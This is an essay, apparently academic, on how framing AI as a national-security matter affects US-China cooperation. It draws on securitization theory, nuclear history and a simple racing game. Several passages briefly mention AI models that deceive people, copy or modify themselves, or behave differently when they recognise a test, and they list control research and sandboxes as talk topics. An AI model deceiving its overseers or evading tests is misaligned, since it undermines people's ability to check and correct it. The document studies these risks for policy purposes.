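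The Cold War was a macrosecuritization even though it divided the world. Leaders on each side claimed to defend a whole way of life, and that claim took priority over smaller quarrels. Greece and Turkey, for example, belonged to the same alliance against the Soviet Union despite their own disputes. A larger referent object therefore doesn't guarantee wider cooperation, because defending it can also mean opposing a larger enemy.

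### Sears's comparison of ten threats

In *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, the Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears (2023) asks why states so often fail to act against dangers that could end civilization. He argues that two ways of framing such a danger compete. "Humanity securitization" treats the technology itself as the threat and mutual restraint as the response. "National securitization" treats a rival as the threat and military strength and deterrence as the response. There is no world government to act for humanity, so the outcome depends on the great powers. When they fear each other more than they fear the technology, macrosecuritization fails.

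Sears names three conditions that help determine which framing prevails: how stable the distribution of power is, which domestic groups have the influence and the motive to make security claims, and what leaders believe about the threat.

He studied three cases in detail: international control of atomic energy (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and AI (from 2014). He treated seven others more briefly: nuclear proliferation, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, nuclear winter, the ozone hole, global warming, the "climate emergency" and biodiversity loss. Biological weapons, nuclear proliferation, nuclear winter and the ozone hole count as at least partial successes.

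Sears defines failure as a case in which someone with a reasonable claim to be heard presents an issue as an existential threat to humanity and proposes extraordinary action, but states do too little to reduce or neutralize the danger. Because an inadequate response is part of the definition, only the claim that national framing causes it can be tested.

Scholars can also disagree about what is adequate. Uchaev and Kvartalnov, in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, judge that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons has succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with counting non-proliferation as even a partial success. The Biological Weapons Convention is another doubtful success, because it provided for no inspections and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ weapons programme after signing.

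A deeper problem with the comparison is that intense rivalry could lead governments both to talk about national security and to refuse cooperation, in which case the talk might make little difference. Detailed histories can help by showing whether leaders seriously considered cooperation before the national framing prevailed, but three cases can't establish a general law. The AI case also ends early. Sears defended the thesis in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles 2023), a month before the release of ChatGPT, and died the following March.

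### Why international atomic control failed

In March 1946 an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and run its most dangerous nuclear plants. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a stricter version to the United Nations in June. He told the delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead", in a speech that Lewis Jones (2025) quotes in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*.

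Under Baruch's plan, no great power could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs before any controls. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

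Baruch appealed to the survival of humanity in the strongest terms. But his plan would have left the United States as the only country with the bomb during the transition, and Gromyko's would have required Washington to disarm before it could check on Moscow. In a deal trading chips for AI safety, the two sides would also have to settle who acts first.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article by Matthew Rendall of the University of Nottingham, gives two further reasons why nuclear weapons still exist. One is that people disagreed about the threat when it would have been easiest to stop. Leading scientists and many politicians called for international control or even world government, but President Truman was only half convinced and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognized the danger, governments had built their defence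 policies around the bomb. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows what harm it will do.

Rendall's other reason is that the benefits come early. Nuclear deterrence probably makes major wars rarer, but it would make any that occurred far more destructive. If it has a 1% chance of failing each year, the risk is about 8% over a president's eight years in office and about 63% over a century. In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, Rendall calls deterrence a "front-loaded good" because the generations nearest to the present get most of the benefit. Surveys suggest that voters don't press leaders to look further ahead. Many Americans and Russians have thought that a nuclear war could well kill them, but most didn't name it among their country's biggest problems.

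AI could follow the same path if each new model brings large profits and seems only slightly more dangerous than the last. The comparison would be weaker if AI were dangerous only until researchers learned to make it safe. Rendall doubts it is that simple, because the problem might take a long time to solve and might not stay solved.

Other scholars put more weight on the international system. Uchaev and Kvartalnov argue that policymakers in a world of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" global threats, which seems to mean treating them as permanent conditions. Lewis Jones argues that the routines of deterrence give states a stable sense of identity. Early agreement about the danger of AI could still help if Rendall is right, but if the system of states is to blame, governments would have to change that system, which they are unlikely to do before the next generation of AI models.

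### Futerman's case against Aschenbrenner

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay about the coming of AI far more capable than humans. He argued that the US government would have to take charge of building it, in a secret programme he called "the Project", and stay ahead of China. Gideon Futerman, who researches extreme risks, used Sears's thesis to argue that the essay made the world it described more likely.

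Futerman starts from the basic premise of securitization theory, that societies choose what counts as a security threat. If a neighbour's missile killed five people, a country might bomb the launch site, but nobody would expect it to bomb the neighbour's coal plant if pollution from the plant killed ten of its people a year. The difference is reasonable, though, because more missiles may follow the first.

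Futerman's next premise is Sears's finding that national framings have a poor record against threats to humanity. This finding is suggestive but not proven. He then shows convincingly that Aschenbrenner's essay uses a national framing. The essay mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of its seven uses of "existential", three refer to a race with China and only one clearly refers to AI's danger to humanity. Aschenbrenner also writes of protecting "the free world", but that is still one bloc of countries, as it was in the Cold War, rather than all of humanity.

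He also has to show that such writing influences events. He points out that experts have shaped earlier debates about nuclear weapons, the ozone layer and the climate, and that people connected with AI safety hold influential posts. But the physicists he mentions were more successful at getting the bomb built than at getting it controlled. Experts may find it easier to start a national programme than to replace one with international restraint.

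Futerman's most important premise is that national framing closes off safer choices, such as a pause or a joint international project. Aschenbrenner answers that a lead of one or two years, instead of one or two months, would let the United States spend perhaps six extra months on safety at the most dangerous stage. Futerman replies that a security establishment may not slow down even when it is ahead. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany's bomb effort had failed, and in the late 1950s many Americans believed the Soviet Union was ahead in a "missile gap" when the United States was. He adds that if China believed American AI was about to defeat its nuclear deterrent, it might attack first.

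Finally, Futerman argues that restraint is feasible. If the most advanced AI is so expensive that it could be funded only by declaring a national emergency, not declaring one would slow its development. Nobody has such AI yet, whereas the United States already had the bomb in 1946. He also notes that governments drew up and negotiated the Baruch Plan within about a year, which shows how quickly they can negotiate, although these negotiations failed.

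Futerman shows that Aschenbrenner dismissed the alternatives too quickly. But this doesn't mean that Washington and Beijing would choose one of them if influential people wrote differently about AI.

### Would different words change what states do?

States may talk about national security because their circumstances give them incentives to. Stalin would probably have wanted a bomb however Baruch described the danger. Two of Sears's own conditions, the distribution of power and the interests of domestic groups, are largely about incentives. In the successes he compares, the great powers also tended to have national reasons to act.

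| Threat | Outcome | National reasons for the great powers to act |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | Failure | Weak: Washington had the bomb and Moscow wanted one |
| Nuclear proliferation, 1968 treaty | Partial success | Strong: the nuclear powers kept their weapons while other members gave up the option |
| Biological weapons, 1972 treaty | Partial success | Fairly strong: Washington had nuclear weapons and didn't want poorer states to have a cheap substitute |
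| Ozone layer, 1987 treaty | At least partial success | Strong: substitutes were affordable and the benefits included less skin cancer at home |
| Global warming | Failure so far | Weaker: each country pays now for benefits that come later and go to everyone |

A simple game shows when a change of framing could matter. Two governments each decide whether to race to build a dangerous AI. Leaving aside the danger, a government that races alone gets +2 and the one left behind gets −4. If both race, each gets −1 because of the expense. If both hold back, each gets 0. Each racer also adds to the risk of a disaster that would hit both countries, and *e* is the expected loss to each country per racer.

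| *e* | If the rival holds back | If the rival races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Race (+1 rather than 0) | Race (−3 rather than −5) | Both race |
| 2.5 | Hold back (0 rather than −0.5) | Race (−6 rather than −6.5) | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| 4 | Hold back (0 rather than −2) | Hold back (−8 rather than −9) | Both hold back |

If *e* is 1 and leaders care only about their own country, calling AI a threat to humanity does not change what they do. If evidence persuades them that *e* is really 4, they hold back even if they still care only about their own country. At values in between, their choice depends on whether each trusts the other to hold back.

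Making humanity the referent object would go further. With *e* at 1, a leader who gave both countries equal weight would hold back even if the rival raced, because the two would lose 4 points in total instead of 6. But that leader's own country would lose 5 points instead of 3, and few governments could survive that choice. Convincing leaders that the danger is large therefore looks more promising than convincing them to put humanity first.

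Words can still affect how leaders understand their interests. The United States had plenty of nuclear weapons in the early 1960s, but it kept its biological weapons until President Nixon renounced them in 1969. By then, scientists had been lobbying officials against the programme.

Domestic interests also influence the language leaders hear. In 2025 the Trump administration asked for comments on its planned AI policy, and Abiri found that major AI companies had thoroughly adopted the language of national security. Amazon wrote that the country's security interests "are best served by policies that enhance technological dynamism and open markets". Those policies would also suit Amazon. Anyone who wants leaders to think about humanity's security has to compete with companies that profit from framing AI as a matter of national security.

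A national framing can also support restraint. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, recommends viewing AI through a "national security lens". It proposes tracking AI chips to keep them from rogue actors, and deterring dangerous projects with the threat of sabotage. Restraint between the great powers would depend more on threats than on trust, and one side could misjudge when to carry out its threats.

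Futerman himself later made a case that leaders in Washington could accept without changing the referent object from the nation to humanity. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), he and Corin Katzke argue that a race to superintelligence would be self-defeating even for a country concerned with its national interests. A rival that felt its existence was at stake might attack, and spies might steal the leading model, as Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project.

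### Who speaks for humanity?

In 2020 Sears proposed "existential security", a policy framework for protecting humankind from dangers that humans create. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) welcome his attempt to define security in this context but warn that powerful states could present their own interests as humanity's. They fear rule by a "global security elite".

Hobson and Corry doubt that "humanity" is a neutral category. Colonial powers denied that some people were fully human or civilized, and committed violence in the name of humanity and civilization. Speaking of one endangered humanity can also hide that some people create more of the danger and others are more exposed to it. They add that emergency powers become harder to limit when officials use them against distant risks as well as immediate threats. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable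 world hypothesis". Bostrom suggests that if some future technology made mass destruction easy, preventing it might require constant surveillance of everyone.

National security institutions would probably have to carry out any such programme, and they might bring their habits of secrecy and of dividing the world into friends and enemies. Sears gives some grounds for this worry in another paper, where he defined a great power as a state that could destroy humanity and identified only the United States, China and Russia. If only these states can act for humanity, those best able to endanger it would also decide how to protect it.

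This is a good argument for giving other countries a say and limiting emergency powers, but a weaker one against acting at all, since a global AI disaster would also harm people in poor countries. The ozone treaty shows that protecting everyone doesn't require rule by an elite. Its members agreed on ordinary limits for particular chemicals, gave developing countries extra time and set up a fund to help them comply.

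### The language of the 2026 talks

American and Chinese leaders described the AI danger in several ways in 2026. Their statements about what was at risk, and from whom, indicate the referent object better than whether they used the word "human".

| Statement or agreement | Who seems to be in danger | Source of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI "always under human control" (Xi, September) | Possibly everyone | AI itself |
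| Human involvement in military decisions (Bessent's account, November) | Both countries and anyone caught in a war | Mistakes by AI |
| Keeping models from non-state actors (Bessent, May) | States, banks and the public | Criminals and terrorists |
| The American lead as a defence (Bessent, November) | The United States | Chinese models |

The phrase "human control" comes closest to making humanity the referent object, because it does not require an enemy state. But it describes who should be in charge, which in practice means each country's own officials. If a Chinese general personally approves an AI's choice of target, the weapon is under human control, but the people it is aimed at are no safer. Xi also proposed no exceptional measure to accompany the phrase. His statement was at most a securitizing move, and the incident channel and the exchange of testing methods look more like risk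 management.

Keeping strong models from non-state actors is mainly a defence against an enemy that the two states share. This can still be macrosecuritization, since the referent object is larger than either state, but that object is closer to the existing order of states than to humanity. The campaign against terrorism after 2001 was similar. Washington and Beijing cooperated, and in 2002 the United States put a Uyghur militant group on a terrorism list. China later used the language of counterterrorism to justify repression in Xinjiang, and the two powers remained rivals despite their common enemy. Hobson and Corry's warning applies here, even though neither government claimed to be acting for all of humanity.

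A shared enemy makes agreement easier because most of the restrictions fall on somebody else. The nuclear powers found it much easier to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons than to give up their own. Washington and Beijing could similarly agree to keep powerful models away from hackers while their own laboratories built stronger ones. If they were treating AI as a threat to humanity, each would have to accept limits on its own leading laboratories, partly for the other country's safety. Neither government's account of the September agreement mentions such limits.

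## Does national security framing rule out separate technical talks?

Washington and Beijing could hold useful technical talks without restricting their AI laboratories. Their specialists could, for instance, compare ways of testing models or agree on what to report after an accident. But governments that treat AI as a matter of national survival may not let those specialists share anything useful.

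### The foreclosure argument

The case for thinking that security framing forecloses technical talks has four premises:

1. Security framing moves decisions about AI from technical agencies to security officials.
2. It widens the range of knowledge that officials treat as sensitive.
3. It makes any exchange look like help to a rival.
4. Technical talks need experts whom governments trust to speak freely, and those experts have to share details.

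If all four are true, separate technical talks become impossible once both governments have securitized AI.

The conclusion that separate technical talks are impossible follows only if the premises hold for every official, subject and exchange. If security framing only tends to have these effects, it makes talks harder or narrower. Nuclear weapons are a good test, because governments have treated them as a matter of survival for eighty years.

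### Who decides, and what they allow

Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, until 1997. He wanted its scientists to work directly with China's weapons scientists, as they had begun to do with Russia's in 1992. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that the State Department limited the work to preventing proliferation and safeguarding nuclear material. The laboratories had to coordinate with a group of officials from six government bodies on all their contacts, and they lost the close ties they had built with the Chinese weapons scientists.

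This supports the premise that security framing takes decisions away from technical people. But the officials narrowed the talks without ending them. The programme still held five major workshops in its first two years. In June 1998 specialists from both countries spent a week in Beijing demonstrating how to protect and track nuclear material.

A spying scandal ended the exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories. In 1999 a US House committee led by Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced warheads. American agencies and Congress then strongly discouraged contact with Chinese nuclear scientists, and Beijing cut off all contact with the US Energy Department's laboratories for several years. Cooperation between the two countries' weapons laboratories has never recovered.

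Securitization closed the channel between the people with the most sensitive knowledge, but less sensitive channels stayed open. The American nuclear regulator kept working with its Chinese counterpart on civilian power, and one of its commissioners visited China in 2001. Chinese weapons scientists continued to meet American academics. The Energy Department's laboratories later resumed work with China's civilian institutes, and before the 2008 Olympics they helped improve security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material.

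Even those talks have suffered since. In July 2026, American and Chinese experts met near Beijing at a nuclear security centre that their governments had opened together ten years earlier. They met unofficially because strategic competition had derailed official engagement on the subject, according to NTI (2026), the American non-profit that helped organize the meeting.

Security officials aren't always an obstacle to technical talks. The naval officers who ran the Incidents at Sea agreement were also the technical experts. Finance and trade officials, not security officials, are in charge of the 2026 AI talks, but they can still fail to hand the technical work to people who understand it. Political control can make technical talks possible as well as restrict them. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told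 an audience in October that "it matters to have that kind of green light from the top in China". Chinese experts who lack that approval may find it safer to say little.

### Some knowledge is more sensitive than other knowledge

The premise about sensitive knowledge treats AI safety as a single subject. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, divide it up. They consider four risks that a government runs when it cooperates with a rival:

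- The work could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, because some safety techniques also make models perform better. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers is one example.
- It could improve the rival's AI more than the government's own.
- It could expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in the country's computer networks.
- It could give a hostile partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

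They apply these criteria to four fields. They judge verification methods and shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, to be less challenging for rivals. They consider shared infrastructure, such as computing clusters, and evaluations (tests of what a model can do) to be harder.

| Risk | Verification methods | Evaluations of dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing AI everywhere | Unlikely when the method only confirms a known fact, such as how much computing power a company used | Unlikely directly, though developers may compete to score well on a hard test |
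| Helping the rival more | Avoidable if both sides already know what they are checking | Serious if testers share ways of getting the best performance out of a model |
| Exposing other secrets | Possible if inspectors enter data centres or need details of chips | Likely for cyberattack tests, less so for tests of false or biased answers |
| Giving an opening for harm | A partner could build in a way to fake compliance | Joint tests may give a partner access to models, while shared question sets carry little risk |

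Verification is easier because it can start from a claim someone has already made. The Open Skies Treaty worked this way. It let countries photograph each other's territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, so the host knew in advance how much a visitor could see.

Sharing methods for testing dangerous capabilities can also help others make models more capable. To find out whether a model can hack into a bank, testers must try to get its best performance, and the methods they use can be useful beyond the test. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. A precise score for hacking ability would also help anyone trying to build a better hacking model.

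These ratings are expert judgements, not measurements. Bucknall and colleagues did not aim to compare the benefits of the four fields, so the safest subject could also be the least useful. Verification carries some of each risk in the table, so a government that was nervous enough could refuse to discuss that too. But it would need a very broad idea of sensitive knowledge to refuse to discuss the definition of an incident.

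On these criteria, the two governments chose one easy subject and one hard one in 2026. The incident channel is the easy one because it belongs with shared protocols. Exchanging methods for testing models before release, as Bessent said he expected in November, is harder because it falls under evaluations. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters altogether and discuss incident reporting or risk management.

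Excluding all testing from the talks may go too far, because some tests reveal less than others. At the October event, Sheehan suggested exchanges on testing for loss of control, on models that behave differently when they recognize a test, and on sandboxes, the closed computer environments meant to contain a model. Bucknall and colleagues think evaluating the systems that monitor and control a model seems to avoid the risks of evaluating the model itself. Washington and Beijing could start with these topics and leave out tests of hacking or biological weapons.

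### What the co-authorship figures show

Scientists in the two countries also work together without waiting for their governments. American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers and has remained so since, though most American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-author.

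This seems at first to be strong evidence that national security framing doesn't rule out separate technical talks, since the American government already described China as a technological rival in those years. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran a campaign against Chinese economic espionage and prosecuted several university scientists, yet China kept its place at the top.

But Bucknall and colleagues left out the incomplete figures for 2023 and 2024, so their series ends just as the United States introduced its sweeping chip controls in October 2022 and can't show whether collaboration survived the most intense period of securitization. China could also stay in first place while the number of joint papers fell, if other countries' numbers fell too or had always been low. And researchers who publish a paper have already decided that its contents are safe to share, while officials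 comparing unpublished tests of the latest models would have much more to hide.

### Helping a rival on purpose

The Cox Report led to a lasting belief that any exchange with China's weapons scientists must have harmed the United States. In the early 2000s both sides wanted to revive the laboratory programme. General Qian Shaojun, who ran China's nuclear weapons research, asked for a letter saying that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who headed the US nuclear security agency, could get his colleagues in Washington to agree to "legal" but not "beneficial", and the laboratories never resumed the programme.

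The suspicion had some basis. An official American panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified warhead information through espionage, and that this had probably sped up parts of its programme. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones.

Hecker, who defends the cooperation, believes Chinese visitors mainly wanted to learn how American laboratories trained people and did research. China's weapons academy later rebuilt itself along similar lines, which rules on classified documents could hardly have prevented. An AI exchange could pose the same risk by teaching a rival how a good laboratory works.

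Yet ending the cooperation didn't stop China's weapons programme either. China went on working with Russia's weapons institutes, and its arsenal has grown to perhaps 600 warheads. Nobody can know how fast the programme would have advanced with more American contact, but the break clearly hurt the United States too, because Washington lost one of its few ways to learn about China's work.

In other cases, governments have helped a rival because they thought it was in their own interest. In the early 1960s, at the height of the Cold War, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. An accidental Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities, so Washington gained from better Soviet locks. The early locks were also simple enough to explain without giving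 away secrets about the weapons.

Technical talks don't always require shared detail. Sometimes an idea is enough, and the other side's engineers can work out the rest. Chan suggests something similar for AI incidents. Under what he calls "selective sharing", the two governments would begin by sharing limited information, some of it already public, and negotiate detailed disclosure rules later.

Jeffrey Ding's comparison of American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China finds that complex safety technologies require sustained technical work and a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. One country could describe a basic warhead lock to an enemy in a conversation, but sharing a modern one might require engineers to discuss how the warhead works. Ding's study is one of 43 works looking for lessons in nuclear history that Hatz (2025)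 reviews in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*.

### Exchanges that needed detail

Two later programmes show that rivals can also share details. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured the force of an American nuclear explosion in Nevada. A month later American scientists did the same at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The American method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. Scientists worked out the explosion's force from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable.

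The two governments had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but American critics doubted that compliance could be verified. The joint experiment helped the governments agree on how to verify it, and the treaty took effect in 1990. Its rules let the host country add devices that kept the measuring equipment from picking up other information about the bomb. Soviet and American scientists worked at each other's most secret sites, on a question narrow enough for both governments to accept.

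The US–Russian laboratory programme began in 1992, a few weeks after the Soviet Union dissolved. American officials feared that Russia's impoverished nuclear complex would lose track of its material or experts. Scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories worked together on safeguards and basic research, and much of the work lasted until relations collapsed over Ukraine in 2014.

Hecker says the Americans and Russians could work as peers because the United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715. China had carried out only 45, so it had more to learn from an exchange. This may be encouraging for AI, because an exchange looks less one-sided when the gap is small. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate from October 2026 that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by only about 3% on benchmark scores, compared with 15% earlier in the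 year. But a small gap also means that a small leak can change which side is ahead.

The successful exchanges were possible because each government expected to be safer if the other learned something, each could control what it revealed, and leaders approved the contact. Russia's need for money also helped in the 1990s, but China has no comparable incentive to join talks.

It is harder to control what a government reveals in talks about AI than in talks about nuclear weapons, because a better way of controlling an AI model can also make the model more useful, while a better lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. Hatz also lists general objections to the nuclear comparison: AI has uses throughout the economy, outsiders have trouble detecting it, and private companies play a large part in its development. An American official who agreed to share a company's test methods would first need to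 get them from the company. These differences make the nuclear cases poor models, but the cases still show that rivals can hold technical talks about something they consider vital to their survival.

### Why a vital issue is hard to trade

Security framing may do more damage to package deals than to technical talks. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) helps explain why. Fearon asked why states fight destructive wars when both sides would usually be better off with a settlement that reflected the likely result.

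Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 point. The first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 0.1 points by fighting, whoever wins. War is then worth 0.5 points to the first state and 0.3 to the second. Any division that gives the first between 0.5 and 0.7 points is better for both than fighting.

If the two states can't divide the prize, one gets all of it, and the other would rather fight than get nothing. Scholars call such an issue indivisible. Fearon doubted that truly indivisible issues cause many wars, because states can usually add a side payment. In the example, the first state could take the whole prize and give the second something worth between 0.3 and 0.5 on another issue. Fearon thought that when leaders can't make side payments, the reason is usually domestic politics rather than the nature of the issue.

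Chips are physically easy to divide. In the earlier example of a harmful chip sale, selling 60% of the chips left both countries better off, although the United States would have refused a full sale and China would have refused an accord with no chips. If American leaders have told the public that no advanced chip can safely go to China, they can no longer agree to the 60% sale.

Goddard (2010), in *Constructing Indivisibility*, objects that theories of rational bargaining assume this problem away instead of explaining it. Goddard studied territory and argues that the way politicians justify their claims to it makes it indivisible. Leaders who justify a claim in terms that the other side can't recognize as legitimate find it hard to compromise later. Officials who claim that the nation's survival depends on chip controls could have the same difficulty, while officials who had only called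 the controls useful could relax them in return for a good enough concession.

Leaders can sometimes trade concessions on vital security issues if they do so in secret. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles from Cuba, and the United States privately promised to remove its own from Turkey. President Kennedy insisted on secrecy because the exchange would have looked like a surrender to threats. It also helped that each side gave up the same kind of thing. A leader can defend giving up missiles more easily if the other side also gives up missiles than if it agrees to buy soybeans. For the same reason, two governments that have securitized AI may find it easier to exchange one AI restriction for another than to exchange chips for tariffs.

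The difficulty affects both sides of a chips-for-safety deal, because Beijing regards its most advanced models as vital too.

### When refusing to trade protects the talks

A government that can't trade away its chip controls also gives its rival less reason to suspend the safety talks to gain leverage. Suppose the talks are worth 1 point to China and looser chip controls are worth 3. Beijing considers suspending the talks until Washington relaxes the controls. If Washington gives in, China gets the chips and the talks resume, for a total of 4. If Washington refuses, China gets nothing.

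Suspending the talks is worth more to Beijing than the 1 point it gets from continuing them if the chance that Washington gives in is above one in four. If Beijing is certain that Washington will refuse, it loses the talks and gains nothing by walking out. Securitized controls can therefore help keep technical talks separate, even though they block a package deal.

Keeping technical talks separate from chip export controls works only if China values the talks for themselves. If Beijing sees no value in them without concessions on chips, it has no reason to attend once the United States firmly refuses to make any. The 2024 Geneva talks seem to have had this problem.

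The protection also depends on what Beijing expects Washington to do. In this example, suspension would become worthwhile if Washington's easing of chip controls in 2025 raised Beijing's estimate of the chance of another concession from 10% to 30%. Washington's conduct in the trade talks would be enough to cause this, even if it offered no chips in the AI talks.

The damage may be smaller than that suggests. Beijing's leverage in 2025 came from rare earths, and suspending AI safety talks would put much less pressure on Washington. A Chinese official who wanted more chips would probably threaten rare earth supplies again rather than suspend the talks. American officials could also rebuild some credibility by refusing later requests, and the tighter chip rules of November 2026 may have helped.

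### Fear as a reason to talk

Security framing can also make governments want to talk. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities, and concern about AI rose in both Washington and Beijing. In July, as Chow reported, Jeannette Chu, the export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, described dialogue with China as "self-preservation from a national security standpoint".

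This argument works much better in Washington than an appeal to friendship, and it resembles the reasons for sharing nuclear locks. But Chu also asked how Americans could exploit Chinese vulnerabilities if they knew nothing about them. A Chinese official who heard that would have good reason to keep the conversation short. When intelligence is the motive for talking, each side tries to learn more than it reveals, and the experts may exchange very little.

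Fear of losing control of AI has less of this problem, since neither government gains from a system that nobody controls. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements from both countries and found similar worries. A Chinese standards committee told companies to be careful with models that could deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. American senators from both parties warned that foreign adversaries and terrorists could misuse powerful AI. Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection shows that influential people in both countries could describe the danger in terms the other side would recognize, but not how common such views are.

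Fear of cyberattacks did the most to restart the talks in 2026, but by Bucknall and colleagues' criteria, this is one of the hardest subjects for detailed cooperation. To test how much damage a model could do to a country's networks, experts may have to know how those networks work, which neither government will want to explain to the other. A warning channel avoids this problem because a government can report that an AI system is attacking banks without revealing how its own banks defend themselves. This probably helps explain why the two governments made more visible progress on such a channel than on joint testing.

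Security framing can also change what the experts mean by safety. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that talk of an arms race with China has helped AI companies replace established safety engineering with weaker standards of their own. If so, American and Chinese experts could meet regularly and still accept risks that an aviation or nuclear engineer would reject. But Khlaaf and Myers West also point out that American engineers developed strict methods for judging nuclear risks during the Cold War arms race, which shows that rivalry doesn't have to prevent high standards.

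### Which versions of the claim survive

Governments can hold technical talks on an issue even when they frame it as a matter of national security. Soviet and American scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions while their governments had thousands of warheads aimed at each other. The reasons governments give for treating AI as a threat can also be reasons to send experts to a meeting.

Security framing does tend to end the exchanges that involve the most sensitive knowledge, and a scandal can keep them from resuming for decades. For AI, it probably rules out detailed work on cyberattack or weapons tests for now, but still allows incident reports, shared definitions, some verification methods and research on controlling models. A large spying case at an American AI company could end some of these too, as the Cox Report ended the nuclear laboratories' exchanges.

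In another version of this worry, governments keep a dialogue going between ministers but never give technical staff the authority to discuss anything in depth. The record of 2026 fits this, since the leaders discussed AI in November but the promised session of the dialogue apparently didn't take place. It is too early to blame securitization, because the ministers were also busy with tariffs and have few AI specialists. If a session with specialists does take place, the subjects they are allowed to discuss will be better evidence than the meeting itself.

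The claim is strongest for bargaining. Leaders who have called chips vital to national survival will find it hard to trade them openly for a safety accord, although they may still do it secretly or after changing their public argument. Washington's decisions in 2025 show that such a position can soften quickly when the other side has something American industry needs.
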